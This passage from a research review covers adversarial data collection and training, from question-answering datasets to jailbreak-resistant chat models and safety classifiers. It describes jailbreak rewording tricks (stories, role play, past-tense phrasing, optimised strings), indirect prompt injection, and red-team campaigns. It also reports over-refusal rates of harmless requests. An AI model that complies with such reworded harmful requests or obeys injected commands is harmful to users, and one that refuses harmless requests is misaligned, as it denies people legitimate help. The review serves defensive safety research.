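The Redwood study lacked a group of writers who weren't trying to fool a model. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues included one in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (2021). They randomly assigned 741 workers to three groups, which wrote questions about the same short Wikipedia passages for the same basic pay. One group tried to fool the language model BERT, the second tried to fool another model, ELECTRA, and the third wrote with no model present. The models answered questions by highlighting words in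 the passage. The two adversarial groups also earned a bonus for each question that fooled the model, and these bonuses could double their pay.

For the comparison with BERT, Kaushik and colleagues built three training sets of about 11,300 questions each. The first contained only questions that had fooled BERT. The second drew questions at random from the same adversarial group, whether or not they had fooled BERT. The third drew from the standard group. All three had the same number of questions about each passage, so they differed only in how people wrote the questions and how the researchers selected them.

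The table shows the percentage of answers from RoBERTa, a third language model, that exactly match the correct one. The original data are 23,100 existing questions about Wikipedia passages. The adversarial tests are three sets from earlier work, and the outside tests are 12 varied question collections. The last two columns are unweighted means of the separate scores.

| Training questions | Original test | Adversarial tests | Outside tests |
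|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 73.5% | 26.7% | 46.6% |
| Standard | 51.0% | 24.3% | 43.9% |
| Adversarial, random selection | 50.6% | 33.5% | 42.6% |
| Adversarial, successful only | 41.4% | 32.8% | 38.0% |
| Original + standard | 73.0% | 28.7% | 47.7% |
| Original + adversarial, random selection | 72.8% | 37.0% | 47.0% |
| Original + adversarial, successful only | 72.6% | 36.9% | 42.2% |

Models trained on questions from the adversarial group scored about 8 to 9 points higher on the adversarial tests than models trained on standard questions. They scored lower on the outside tests, and the gap was much larger when every training question had fooled BERT. Adding these successful questions to the original data lowered the average score on the outside tests by 4.4 points, while adding standard questions raised it by 1.1. The score on the original test fell by less than a point, so a developer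 who checked only clean accuracy on familiar data would hardly have noticed a problem.

Even on the adversarial tests, keeping only the questions that fooled the model worked no better than the random selection. Trying to fool a model seems to change how people write, and removing the failed attempts makes the data worse.

Workers' labelling errors may be part of the reason. If a worker highlights the wrong words as the answer, a correct model appears to have been fooled, so selecting questions that seem to fool the model also selects for these errors. Kaushik and colleagues had other workers check about a fifth of the questions and discarded all of a writer's work if at least 20 per cent of the checks failed. Some errors by the remaining writers could have gone undetected and been concentrated among the questions that seemed to fool the model.

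The successful questions were also less varied. Of the 1,130 questions in each test set, 148 began with "when" in the standard set, 103 in the random adversarial set and 50 in the successful adversarial set. BERT was probably good at finding dates, so the bonus gave workers a reason to avoid asking for them. Samples from the adversarial group contained more numerical questions, which may explain the results on DROP, the only outside test on which both adversarial sets clearly beat the standard one. DROP involves a lot of numerical reasoning, and its creators also collected it adversarially.

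### Twenty rounds on ten passages

Kaushik and colleagues collected questions written to fool fixed models. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace, Williams and colleagues, 2021) tested whether many rounds of retraining would give a better result. To make 20 rounds feasible, the study used only ten passages. Workers read a passage and wrote statements that either followed from it or did not, and RoBERTa classified each statement as one or the other.

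Separate groups of workers wrote statements with no model, with a static model, or with a dynamic model that the researchers retrained after every round. Each group wrote 550 statements per round. At least three other workers labelled every statement, and Wallace and colleagues removed those on which the labellers did not strongly agree. They kept the rest, including those that had not fooled the model. For the test, eight researchers wrote about 1,000 statements on the same ten passages without a model.

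Models trained on ordinary statements were the most accurate for the first four rounds, but then lost their advantage. After 20 rounds, the model trained on the dynamic group's statements scored 84.4 per cent, compared with 93.2 per cent for people. It made 26 per cent fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary statements, which implies that the latter scored about 79 per cent. The model trained on the static group's data scored between these two, and the differences between all three models were statistically significant.

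The data also helped ALBERT, a newer language model that the workers had never attacked. It reached 83.1 per cent with ordinary statements, 84.6 per cent with the static group's and 85.8 per cent with the dynamic group's.

Part of the benefit seems to come from removing accidental clues. A model that saw the statements without the passages guessed 75.4 per cent of the labels correctly in the ordinary data, but only about 69.5 per cent in either adversarial set. The dynamic group also wrote more varied statements, with about 10 per cent more distinct word pairs than the ordinary group. The static group used more distinct word pairs too, but its statements were slightly more alike than the ordinary ones on a measure of overlap. This fits Redwood's experience that writers repeat a trick as long as it works.

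Adversarial statements cost about twice as much each as ordinary ones. Wallace and colleagues argue that they are still better value in the long run, because accuracy levelled off early when models were trained on ordinary statements.

The gains did not extend beyond the ten passages. On two other collections of sentence pairs, all three final models did about as well as the model they started from. One was the test set of MNLI, whose training data had been used to train the starting model, so the extra training also did not visibly hurt performance on familiar material.

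### Questions that imitate human attackers

People are slow and expensive, so Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation*, trained a language model to write in their style. They started with the 30,000 training questions of AdversarialQA, a collection that people had written to defeat three different models. The adversarial tests of Kaushik and colleagues use separate questions from the same collection. The procedure has four steps:

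1. Choose a Wikipedia passage.
2. Pick out phrases that could be answers.
3. Generate a question for each phrase with BART, a language model trained on both ordinary and adversarial questions.
4. Discard or relabel doubtful pairs, for example by checking whether several question-answering models agree on the answer.

No step checks whether a question fools the current model, so this is ordinary data augmentation with adversarial-style questions. The agreement check probably also removes some of the hardest questions.

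Adding the synthetic questions to the training data beat the best previous score on AdversarialQA by 3.7 points, on a 100-point scale that gives partial credit. It also improved performance on nine of the 12 outside tests. New workers who tried to fool the models succeeded 8.8 per cent of the time against the one trained with the synthetic questions and 17.6 per cent of the time against the one trained without them. This is a stronger test than reusing old questions, because the workers could look for weaknesses in the finished model.

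Bartolo and colleagues inspected 30 synthetic questions from each version of the generator. They found 93.3 per cent valid when BART was trained on both ordinary and adversarial questions, and 76.7 per cent when it was trained on adversarial questions alone. Most of the invalid questions were well formed but didn't match the intended answer.

They also trained RoBERTa on nearly 88,000 questions from each version of the question generator and tested it on SQuAD, a standard collection of ordinary questions. It answered 71.9 per cent exactly right after training on questions from the mixed generator, 69.2 per cent with the generator trained only on ordinary questions, and 65.5 per cent with the one trained only on adversarial questions. The mixed generator had the most training examples, which may account for some of its lead. Purely adversarial material again gave the worst results on ordinary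 questions.

### Rounds, variety and the choice of test

The results of Kaushik and colleagues look like the early results of Wallace and colleagues, when ordinary data still worked better. Both studies collected thousands of examples, but Kaushik and colleagues spread theirs over more than 3,400 passages, with about three questions for each. Wallace and colleagues had roughly 700 statements per passage by the end. A few difficult examples about a passage may teach a model only some odd exceptions, while hundreds can cover most of what a reader might be asked about it.

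Retraining between rounds is only part of the explanation, because the static group, whose model never changed, as in the randomised study, also beat the ordinary group in the end. More data for each passage evidently helped even without updates, and the updates added a further gain and more variety.

The choice of tests matters at least as much. Wallace and colleagues found an improvement on new statements about familiar passages but none on other collections, whereas Kaushik and colleagues tested mainly on other collections. The two studies agree more closely when their data are comparable. Wallace and colleagues kept unsuccessful attempts and started from a model that already had a great deal of ordinary training. The closest match in Kaushik and colleagues' randomised study is the original data plus a random selection of adversarial questions, which scored within a point of the standard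 mixture on the other collections.

Redwood may have seen no large loss because adversarial examples made up only 11 per cent of its final training set. But a larger share is not always harmful. When Bartolo and colleagues added AdversarialQA to SQuAD's training questions, adversarial questions made up a quarter of the total, and accuracy on ordinary SQuAD questions rose from 73.2 to 74.2 per cent. AdversarialQA's questions may have been more relevant and more varied than those aimed at BERT alone, because they use the same passages as SQuAD and come from attacks on three models. Some of the rise may also come from simply having 30,000 more questions, since the comparison didn't test the effect of adding the same number of ordinary ones.

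An experiment with many rounds and thousands of passages could test whether the long-term benefit carries over to unfamiliar text. Wallace and colleagues call for work in that direction, on more passages and other tasks such as question answering.

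## Reworded prompts in the safety training of chat models

Developers train chat models to refuse requests for dangerous or abusive material. People try to get around the refusals by rewording their requests, which is called jailbreaking, and developers then train the model to refuse the reworded versions too. This is the same loop as in other adversarial training, except that the label is the desired response, which is a refusal for a harmful request and a useful answer for a harmless one.

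Some rewordings change only the language or the grammar. Others put the request inside a story, give the model a role to play, spread the request over several messages or disguise its key terms. Every rewording must preserve the meaning of the request, because otherwise a refusal may no longer be the right response.

A chat model can wrongly answer a harmful request, which counts as a successful attack, or wrongly refuse a harmless one, which is called over-refusal. Over-refusal and any loss of general helpfulness correspond to the accuracy a classifier loses on clean inputs. A model that refused everything would resist every attack, so attack results mean little without a figure for over-refusal.

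### Harmless look-alikes

*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) describes an automatic way to reword requests and a public training set made with it, WildJailbreak. To find tricks that real users had tried, the researchers first searched two large collections of chatbot conversations for harmful prompts and kept nearly 17,000 that had drawn a harmful reply from a lightly safety-trained model. GPT-4 then identified about 5,700 distinct tricks in these prompts.

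To make a training prompt, a language model rewrites a plain harmful request using two to seven of these tricks, chosen at random. One filter discards rewordings that are off topic, and another discards those that are too mild. The method doesn't check whether the finished prompt fools the model being trained, so in that respect it is ordinary data augmentation, although the tricks come from prompts that fooled an earlier model.

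WildJailbreak contains four kinds of prompt:

| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 50,050 | 50,050 |
| Reworded | 82,728 | 78,706 |

Each harmful prompt comes with a refusal and each harmless one with a helpful answer. A reworded harmful prompt is paired with the refusal from its plain version, much as an altered photograph keeps the original's label. The plain harmless prompts use alarming words or touch on sensitive topics innocently, for example by asking how to avoid bacteria when preparing raw fish. The reworded harmless prompts use the same tricks as the jailbreaks but ask for nothing harmful.

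If every elaborately worded prompt in the training data is harmful, a model can do perfectly in training by refusing any elaborately worded prompt, regardless of its content. Including harmless prompts worded in the same way prevents this, because refusing them counts as an error.

WildTeaming tested this by training the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta. The training data combined 300,000 general examples without refusals and 200,000 examples from WildJailbreak, split equally among the four groups. Other versions of the training data left out some groups. HarmBench and XSTest are outside tests with plainly worded prompts.

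| Safety data added | Reworded harmful prompts answered | Reworded harmless prompts refused | HarmBench: harmful prompts answered | XSTest: harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.0% | 0.8% | 59.1% | 8.4% |
| Plain only | 57.5% | 1.2% | 1.9% | 6.4% |
| Reworded only | 2.5% | 2.8% | 20.8% | 6.8% |
| Harmful only | 0.2% | 54.4% | 5.7% | 10.0% |
| All four groups | 1.7% | 1.6% | 3.1% | 8.8% |

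Training on plain prompts gave little protection against reworded ones. Training on harmful prompts alone stopped nearly every reworded attack, but the model then refused 136 of the 250 reworded harmless prompts. The model trained on all four groups of prompts refused only four of them, though its attack success rate was 1.5 points higher. This over-refusal barely showed up on XSTest, because the harmless prompts in that test are plainly worded. A developer who measured over-refusal only with XSTest would have thought the harmful-only model almost as good as the one trained on all four groups.

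The look-alikes also seem to have helped against attacks. On a separate collection of jailbreaks written by people, attacks succeeded 36.7 per cent of the time against the harmful-only model and 14.0 per cent against the model trained on all four groups. Perhaps the look-alikes made the model's response depend on the request itself, which matters more when the wording is unfamiliar.

General helpfulness hardly changed. With the full safety data, the score on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of conversation, rose from 5.84 to 6.29, while the win rate on AlpacaEval, another test, fell from 75.9 to 74.6 per cent. The very low error rates on reworded prompts should be interpreted with more caution, because the same procedure produced both the training and the test prompts.

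### The share of refusals in the training data

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, found that many chat models answered harmful requests when these were phrased as questions about the past. In a much smaller experiment, they then trained one of the models, GPT-3.5 Turbo, on 394 such rewordings of 50 harmful requests, each paired with the same one-line refusal. They varied the mixture of these refusals and ordinary conversation in the training data.

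They tested the result on 50 other harmful requests, with up to 20 rewordings of each, and counted an attack as successful if any rewording worked. Two language models and a simple set of rules judged the replies. They measured over-refusal with 100 borderline but harmless requests on the same topics. The numbers of ordinary conversations in the table are calculated from the stated shares.

| Refusals in the training data | Ordinary conversations | Over-refusal | Attack success: GPT-4 | Attack success: Llama-3 70B | Attack success: rules |
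|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 3% | 74% | 47% | 73% |
| 2% | about 19,300 | 6% | 24% | 10% | 38% |
| 5% | about 7,500 | 22% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| 10% | about 3,500 | 32% | 2% | 0% | 2% |
| 30% | about 900 | 61% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Raising the share of refusals in the training data from 5 to 30 per cent added practically no robustness and nearly tripled over-refusal. Andriushchenko and Flammarion kept the number of refusals fixed and changed their share by adding or removing ordinary conversations, so the rise in over-refusal comes from having fewer ordinary conversations to offset the refusals.

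The share of refusals in the training data can't fully explain over-refusal. Refusals made up 20 per cent of the data for the full WildTeaming model, which refused only 1.6 per cent of reworded harmless prompts and 8.8 per cent of those in XSTest. Andriushchenko and Flammarion used different models and tests, so the comparison is loose. But the WildTeaming data included harmless prompts chosen to resemble the harmful ones, while Andriushchenko and Flammarion added general conversations. I suspect a few hundred harmless questions about the past would have reduced over-refusal as much as thousands of unrelated conversations, but they did not try this. They expect that more data would improve the trade-off.

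### Training the attacker too

Both of these studies prepared their prompts before training, so the attacks could not adapt as the model improved. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Preference Learning for Robust LLM Alignment*, train an attacker and a defender in turns. Their objective resembles the one for norm-bounded training, with rewordings in place of pixel changes:

$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\min_{x'\in\mathcal{A}(x)}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(y\mid x')}[r(x',y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x')\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x')\big)\Big]$$

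Here 𝒜(x) is the set of rewordings of a prompt x, and the reward r is high when people would prefer the defender's response y. The maximum and minimum have changed places because the formula uses a reward instead of a loss. The KL term, weighted by β, keeps the defender π_θ close to the original model π_ref so that the defender doesn't lose its other abilities.

The training data consist of prompts with two responses each, a preferred one y₊ and a worse one y₋. The attacker and the defender start as copies of the same model, and each round has four steps:

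1. The attacker writes eight rewordings of each of 1,024 prompts.
2. Each rewording x′ receives a score for how strongly it pushes the defender towards the worse response.
3. The attacker learns to prefer the highest-scoring rewording of each prompt to the lowest-scoring one.
4. The defender learns to prefer y₊ to y₋ when it sees the highest-scoring rewording.

The score comes directly from the probabilities that the models give to the two responses:

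$$R(x')=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{def}}(y_-\mid x')}{\pi_{\text{def}}(y_+\mid x')}-\alpha\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_-\mid x')}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_+\mid x')}$$

The first term is high when the defender, π_def, favours the worse response. The second term subtracts part of the original model's tendency to do the same, with α set to 0.2 in the best version. No outside judge has to read the responses. However, the algorithm doesn't check whether a rewording keeps the meaning of the original prompt, even though the two responses were written for the original.

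The table gives results for Mistral-7B, a small open model. The comparison method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains on the same kind of response pairs without rewording the prompts. Another language model wrote the rewordings for the test. The optimised strings are sequences of characters that a search algorithm adds to a request.

| Training | Plain requests answered | Reworded requests answered | Attacks with optimised strings | Refusals on XSTest |
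|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.25% | 46.25% | 67.50% | 20.00% |
| DPO | 32.50% | 33.00% | 58.75% | 29.33% |
| Fixed attacker | 31.25% | 30.50% | 55.00% | 31.56% |
| Attacker that learns | 11.25% | 16.00% | 41.25% | 40.89% |

A fixed attacker did little better than DPO. Most of the gain came from letting the attacker learn as the defender changed, which fits the argument for repeating the loop. The MT-Bench score fell slightly, from 6.78 to 6.59. Llama-3-8B had less room to improve because it already had more safety training, and the success rate of reworded requests fell from 14 to 11 per cent.

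The last column appears to cover all 450 XSTest prompts, although Wang and colleagues describe it as the rate of false refusals on the 250 harmless ones. Its figures of 29.33, 31.56 and 40.89 per cent correspond to whole numbers of prompts out of 450 but not out of 250. For example, 40.89 per cent is 184 out of 450. The other 200 prompts are harmful, and a model should refuse them. If the column does include them, a perfect model would score 44.4 per cent, and many of the additional refusals could be correct. The paper lists the increase in false refusals among the method's limitations, though its abstract mentions only that the model stays useful. But the doubling from 20 to 41 per cent is poor evidence of how much over-refusal the training caused.

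### Instructions hidden in data

Harmful instructions can also come from text the assistant reads while working for a user. An attacker can hide a command in an email or a web page, which is known as an indirect prompt injection. The assistant should ignore the command and carry on with the user's task, so refusing the whole task would also be a failure.

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a report from Google DeepMind, covers adversarial fine-tuning intended to help Google's Gemini models recognise these commands. Google DeepMind combined this training with other defences, and the evaluation of Gemini 2.5 included adaptive attacks, which respond to the defence. A harmless look-alike here would be a document with instructions the user does want followed, such as a recipe or the directions on a form. A model that learned to ignore every instruction in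 a document would be no use for such tasks.

### Classifiers trained on synthetic prompts

Developers can block harmful prompts and responses with separate classifiers instead of retraining the chat model. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system from Anthropic, which develops the Claude chat models. The system targets information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

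The training data start from a "constitution", a written list of forbidden and permitted topics. For chemical weapons, the forbidden list includes purifying restricted chemicals, and the permitted list includes school chemistry and the properties of household products. A language model without refusal training writes prompts and responses on all these topics. Other steps translate and paraphrase them, combine them with known jailbreaking techniques, or ask a model to invent new attacks. Contractors supply additional harmless material. The permitted topics serve the same purpose as WildTeaming's look-alikes, and Sharma and colleagues call them essential for limiting over-refusal.

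Sharma and colleagues warn that poor attack prompts can make the classifiers worse, and recommend checking that each one still gets a harmful answer from an unrestricted model. This check helps keep the labels correct, but it doesn't select prompts that fool the current classifier, so much of the method is again plain data augmentation.

The prototype was very robust but unusable. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to break it, and none found a single method that answered all ten test questions with at least half the detail of an unrestricted model. They estimate that the participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying. But the prototype refused about 44 per cent of the traffic on Anthropic's Claude.ai website. Refusals are a bigger problem there than in Redwood's story generator, which could try again, because a person whose question is blocked gets no answer.

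For the next version, Sharma and colleagues greatly expanded the list of permitted topics, used more kinds of rewording and adjusted the thresholds at which the classifiers block a conversation. They tested it with a constitution limited to chemical weapons. The guarded chat model blocked more than 95 per cent of 5,681 jailbreak attempts made with techniques left out of the training data, compared with 14 per cent for the same model without classifiers. Refusals on ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 of the 5,000 conversations in the sample. The increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry, so it affects people with a legitimate interest in the subject more than the average user. The classifiers added 23.7 per cent to the cost of running the model.

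### A cheaper successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's newer system. Some disguised exchanges look harmful only when prompt and response are read together, so an "exchange classifier" examines both. To save computation, a linear probe first checks every exchange. The probe is a weighted sum of numbers that the chat model already computed while writing its response. It passes about 5.5 per cent of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system combines the two scores.

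The probe has to judge a response while the chat model is still writing it, but each training label describes a whole exchange. A harmful exchange may have a harmless beginning, for which the label "harmful" is wrong. Cunningham and colleagues deal with this by giving each position t in the text its own weight in the loss:

$$w_t=\frac{\exp(\bar z_t/\tau)}{\sum_{t'}\exp(\bar z_{t'}/\tau)}$$

Here z̄_t is the probe's harm score averaged over the last 16 tokens (words or pieces of words), and τ controls how strongly the weights concentrate on high scores. The weight is close to zero where the score is low, so training barely penalizes the probe for low scores at the harmless start of a harmful exchange. High scores in a harmless exchange get a large weight, which discourages over-refusal.

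The table compares the new system with its predecessors. A serious jailbreak is an attack that gets a model to answer more than five of eight test questions with at least half the detail of an unrestricted model.

| System | Relative computing cost | Serious jailbreaks found | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier alone | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
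| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The reduction in computation is large and clear, but the drop in refusals is smaller than the text of the paper suggests. Cunningham and colleagues compare a refusal rate of 0.05 per cent with the 0.38 per cent that Sharma and colleagues reported, but their own figure for the previous generation is 0.073 per cent, so the drop is about a third. Both intermediate systems refused less than the final one. These rates include correct refusals and are averages over all subjects. In a separate test, the probe was more likely than the external classifiers to flag harmless scientific requests.

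The improvement in robustness is plausible but uncertain, because the attackers found so few serious jailbreaks. If the final system and the previous generation were equally easy to break, there would be about a 15 per cent chance that at most one of the 14 jailbreaks was against the final system. However, attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a method that worked on all eight questions.

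### Harmfulness and the choice of judge

All of these results depend on a decision about what is harmful. In *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) argue that what counts as harmful varies with context, culture and personal values. Some tests also combine different problems, such as dangerous advice and copying protected text, in one score, although not every developer trains its model to avoid both. Most studies use a language model to judge what is harmful. Schwinn and colleagues write that such judges are often only slightly more accurate than guessing, and that a company may change its model between studies.

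They make this objection about robustness, but it applies equally to over-refusal. Refusing a borderline request counts as a mistake if the testers consider the request harmless and as a success if they consider it harmful. The trade-off between the two rates can change because the testers judge such requests differently, even if the model stays the same.

In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiment, the measured size of the training's effect depended on the judge. When refusals made up 2 per cent of the training data, attack success fell by 79 per cent as judged by Llama-3 70B, 68 per cent by GPT-4 and 48 per cent by a rule-based judge. By all three measures, the training worked, and attacks almost never succeeded once the share of refusals reached 5 per cent. Only Llama-3 8B judged over-refusal, so those figures can't be checked against another judge's.

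A written constitution makes the definition of harm visible, but the false-positive rate still depends on that definition. With the improved method, Sharma and colleagues report a false-positive rate of about 1.74 per cent on ordinary traffic under their broader weapons constitution, and a 0.38-point increase in refusals under the one limited to chemical weapons. The measures differ slightly, but much of the gap probably comes from the topics covered.

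Schwinn and colleagues recommend narrower tasks whose results a computer can check. For example, researchers could train a model to withhold a key unless the user enters a secret phrase, and then measure how often attackers obtain the key without the phrase. No judge would have to decide what is harmful. They concede that such tasks may miss weaknesses in real chat models, such as the failure on questions about the past, which people found by testing the models directly.

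## Checking that the label is still true

An adversarial example is only worth training on if its label is right. When a norm limit restricts how much a photograph can be changed, the altered version can keep the original's label. A generated face or a rewritten review has no labelled original close enough to take a label from, so its label has to be established in some other way.

### How a search collects wrong labels

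A search for inputs on which the model disagrees with the intended label will find some where the label is wrong, as well as some where the model is. The questions that Kaushik and colleagues collected may include such mislabeled examples.

Some assumed numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose a generator makes 1,000 images, and 2 per cent of them (20 images) don't show what their label says. The model errs on 5 per cent of the other 980, which is 49 images. If the model labels the 20 bad images as people would, it disagrees with their intended labels too. The search then finds 69 disagreements, of which 20, or 29 per cent, have a wrong label. In general, if a share m of the inputs is mislabelled and the model errs on a share e of the rest, the share of wrong labels among the disagreements is

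$$\frac{m}{m+(1-m)\,e}$$

The problem grows as the model improves. If retraining cuts the model's error rate from 5 to 1 per cent and the generator stays the same, the 20 bad images are mixed with only about 10 genuine mistakes, so two thirds of the new examples have the wrong label. Later rounds of the loop therefore need more checking than the first.

The calculation assumes that the images are drawn at random. A gradient search could produce a larger share of wrongly labeled images, because changing the object itself is one way to raise the loss, as when Stable Diffusion drew elephants beside giraffes. The share would be smaller if the model sometimes gave a wrongly labeled image its intended label, because the search would then not select that image.

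*Double Perturbation* (2021) reports a result that fits this account. Its attack searches for variants of a sentence in which swapping a word for a synonym changes a sentiment model's answer. Annotators judged the sentiment of 100 original sentences and the variants found from them, before and after the swap. Their judgement stayed the same for 85 per cent of the originals but only 71 per cent of the variants the search had selected.

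### Votes on generated images

Song and colleagues showed each generated image to five workers and took the majority vote. The workers could also click "N/A" if the image didn't look legitimate or belonged to no class. On real MNIST digits this procedure gave the correct label 99.6 per cent of the time, so it adds little error.

Workers confirmed the labels of 86.6 and 88.8 per cent of the images made against the two certified defences, but the rate varied widely by digit. For most digits it was above 90 per cent. For the digit 1 it was only 48.3 per cent against the weaker defence and 57.3 per cent against the stronger, and 1s accounted for almost two fifths of all the failures.

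Song and colleagues don't explain this. Perhaps a 1 is such a simple shape that the classifiers rarely get a proper one wrong, so a search that has to return 1,000 errors would end up with strokes that are no longer 1s. Whatever the cause, the 1s are an exception to the argument that the classifier is more likely to be at fault than the generator, since more than half of those made to fool the weaker defence were mislabelled.

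A majority vote also hides disagreement. All five workers agreed on only about half of the generated images, though this varied somewhat by dataset. An image still counts as a success if two of the five workers disagree with its label, but it is then a questionable training example.

GAT's images did much better. *Robustness and Generalization via Generative Adversarial Training* reports votes from three workers on each of 4,800 LSUN images, half with altered style and half with altered noise. The majority vote matched the intended label for 99.2 per cent of the images overall. It matched for 98.7 per cent of the style images and 99.7 per cent of the noise images, leaving about 31 and 7 wrong labels. Workers also judged 74.7 per cent of StyleGAN's unaltered pictures to be real, compared with 74.3 per cent of those with altered noise and 70.8 per cent of those with altered style, so the attack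 made the pictures only slightly less convincing.

Several differences could explain the gap between the two studies. StyleGAN generates better images than the AC-GAN, and GAT's search usually takes 2 to 10 steps instead of hundreds. Song and colleagues also included an "N/A" button, which can only have lowered the agreement they measured, and the GAT study doesn't mention one.

### Readers of reworded text

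Human checks of adversarial text have been less reassuring. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, tested TextFooler and an older synonym attack that uses a genetic algorithm. Ten readers rated each altered text on whether the changes preserved its meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack 2.70, both below the 4 that Morris and colleagues require. Readers could also tell film reviews altered by TextFooler from real ones 69.2 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

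In one of its successful attacks, TextFooler changed "hardly memorable" to "just memorable" in a negative review. BERT's prediction switched to "positive" with 99.8 per cent confidence, and some readers would also call the edited review positive.

In a larger study, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023), Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy asked 378 people about short reviews altered by nine word-substitution attacks. The table shows how often readers chose the original sentiment label, how often they suspected that a computer had altered the text, and how well they thought the altered text kept the original meaning, on a scale from 1 to 4.

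| Text | Original label | Suspected | Meaning kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered reviews | 88.8% | 21.4% | – |
| IGA | 87.5% | 59.1% | 2.58 |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 63.9% | 2.09 |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.47 |
| FGA | 84.2% | 46.5% | 2.67 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 2.09 |
| BERTAttack | 71.1% | 63.9% | 2.07 |
| PSO | 63.5% | 68.5% | 1.99 |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 1.70 |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% | 1.70 |
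| All nine attacks | 71.9% | 60.3% | 2.11 |

Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that people would put 28 per cent of the adversarial texts in a different class. But readers also disagreed with the labels of 11 per cent of the unaltered reviews, so the attacks account for about 17 percentage points of the disagreement. For texts altered by BAE and CLARE, the labels matched readers' judgments little more than half the time. Both attacks take their replacement words from a language model, as BERTAttack and A2T-MLM do. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021), people who judged single replacements tended to disagree that the new word kept the meaning, whichever attack produced it.

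TextFooler's row helps reconcile the two studies. The reviews it altered lost much of their meaning but kept their label almost as often as unaltered ones. In tasks that compare two sentences, such as MRPC and RTE, a change in meaning is more likely to change the label.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial GLUE*, report much worse figures from a test set built with 14 methods across five language tasks. Only about 10 per cent of the generated examples kept their original label according to at least four of five annotators. An example failed even if three annotators chose the original label, so the other 90 per cent were not necessarily mislabelled. The rule suits a benchmark, where an ambiguous question is useless, but it would discard much usable training material.

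### What each safeguard misses

Human votes are the most direct check, but they are expensive, and the result depends on how researchers count them. *Adversarial Robustness of Visual Dialog* (2022) reports that 82.0 per cent of answers were unchanged when the responses were averaged, and 86.4 per cent when the same responses were counted by majority vote.

A second classifier is a cheaper check, and Song and colleagues' attack can use its auxiliary classifier for this. In the assumed example, suppose the second classifier also errs on 5 per cent of images, and its mistakes are unrelated to the first one's. Among the images where the first classifier disagrees with the intended label, keeping only those where the second agrees with it would save about 47 of the 49 good images and at most one or two of the 20 bad ones. Real classifiers share many mistakes, so this check would also throw out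 good images that fool both and let through bad images that mislead the second. Song and colleagues did not compare the same attack with and without the auxiliary classifier's term in the loss, so that term's effect is unknown.

Wang and colleagues used extra models in the opposite way. They kept only examples that fooled all three of their models, to find weaknesses that the models share. With the assumed numbers, requiring a second model to disagree with the label too would leave all 20 bad images and only two or three good ones. The real effect is weaker because models share mistakes, but the filter still favours examples with wrong labels. This may be one reason the annotators accepted so few examples.

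Similarity thresholds reject a rewording if a model's numerical representation of it is too far from the original's. Morris and colleagues set TextFooler's thresholds using human ratings instead of guesswork. They raised the minimum similarity between swapped words from 0.5 to 0.9, required 0.98 between whole sentences, and added a grammar checker. Ratings for preserving meaning rose to about 4, and the attack's success rate on film reviews fell from 86.6 to 10.6 per cent, which shows that most of its apparent power came from loose thresholds.

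The model that computes the similarity can miss changes in meaning. The contest entry *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (2024) found that automatic scores for meaning were far more favourable than a manual check, in which only 11 per cent of the adversarial texts kept their meaning. One text turned a "professional athlete" into a "professional maid", and about a quarter of the changes in a sample were plain negations. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2023) likewise calls the usual meaning and grammar checks "highly insufficient". Limiting the number of changed words doesn't solve the problem either, since Dyrmishi and colleagues found no link between that number and whether readers still chose the original label.

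A cap on search steps, such as GAT's limit of ten, doesn't remove pictures whose labels were wrong before the search began. It may also favour pictures near the border between two classes, since these need the fewest steps to cross it, and people may find them ambiguous too.

The newest safeguard is a language model that judges whether two texts mean the same thing. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026) compared such a judge with two people on 150 examples, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.68 between the judge and one person, 0.64 between the judge and the other, and 0.63 between the two people. This suggests that the judge is about as good as another human reader.

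Strict judges also discard good examples. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) tested two language models as judges on 529 pairs of original and edited reviews. Each edit was meant to change the review's opinion of the food or the service. The acceptance rule rejected 84 per cent of the edits that had failed according to human labels, but also half of those that had succeeded. At these rates, filtering the 69 assumed disagreements would leave 28 examples, about 3 of them with wrong labels, which lowers the error rate from 29 per cent to 12. The models reversed 6 to 14 per cent of their verdicts when shown the accepted edits again in a different order.

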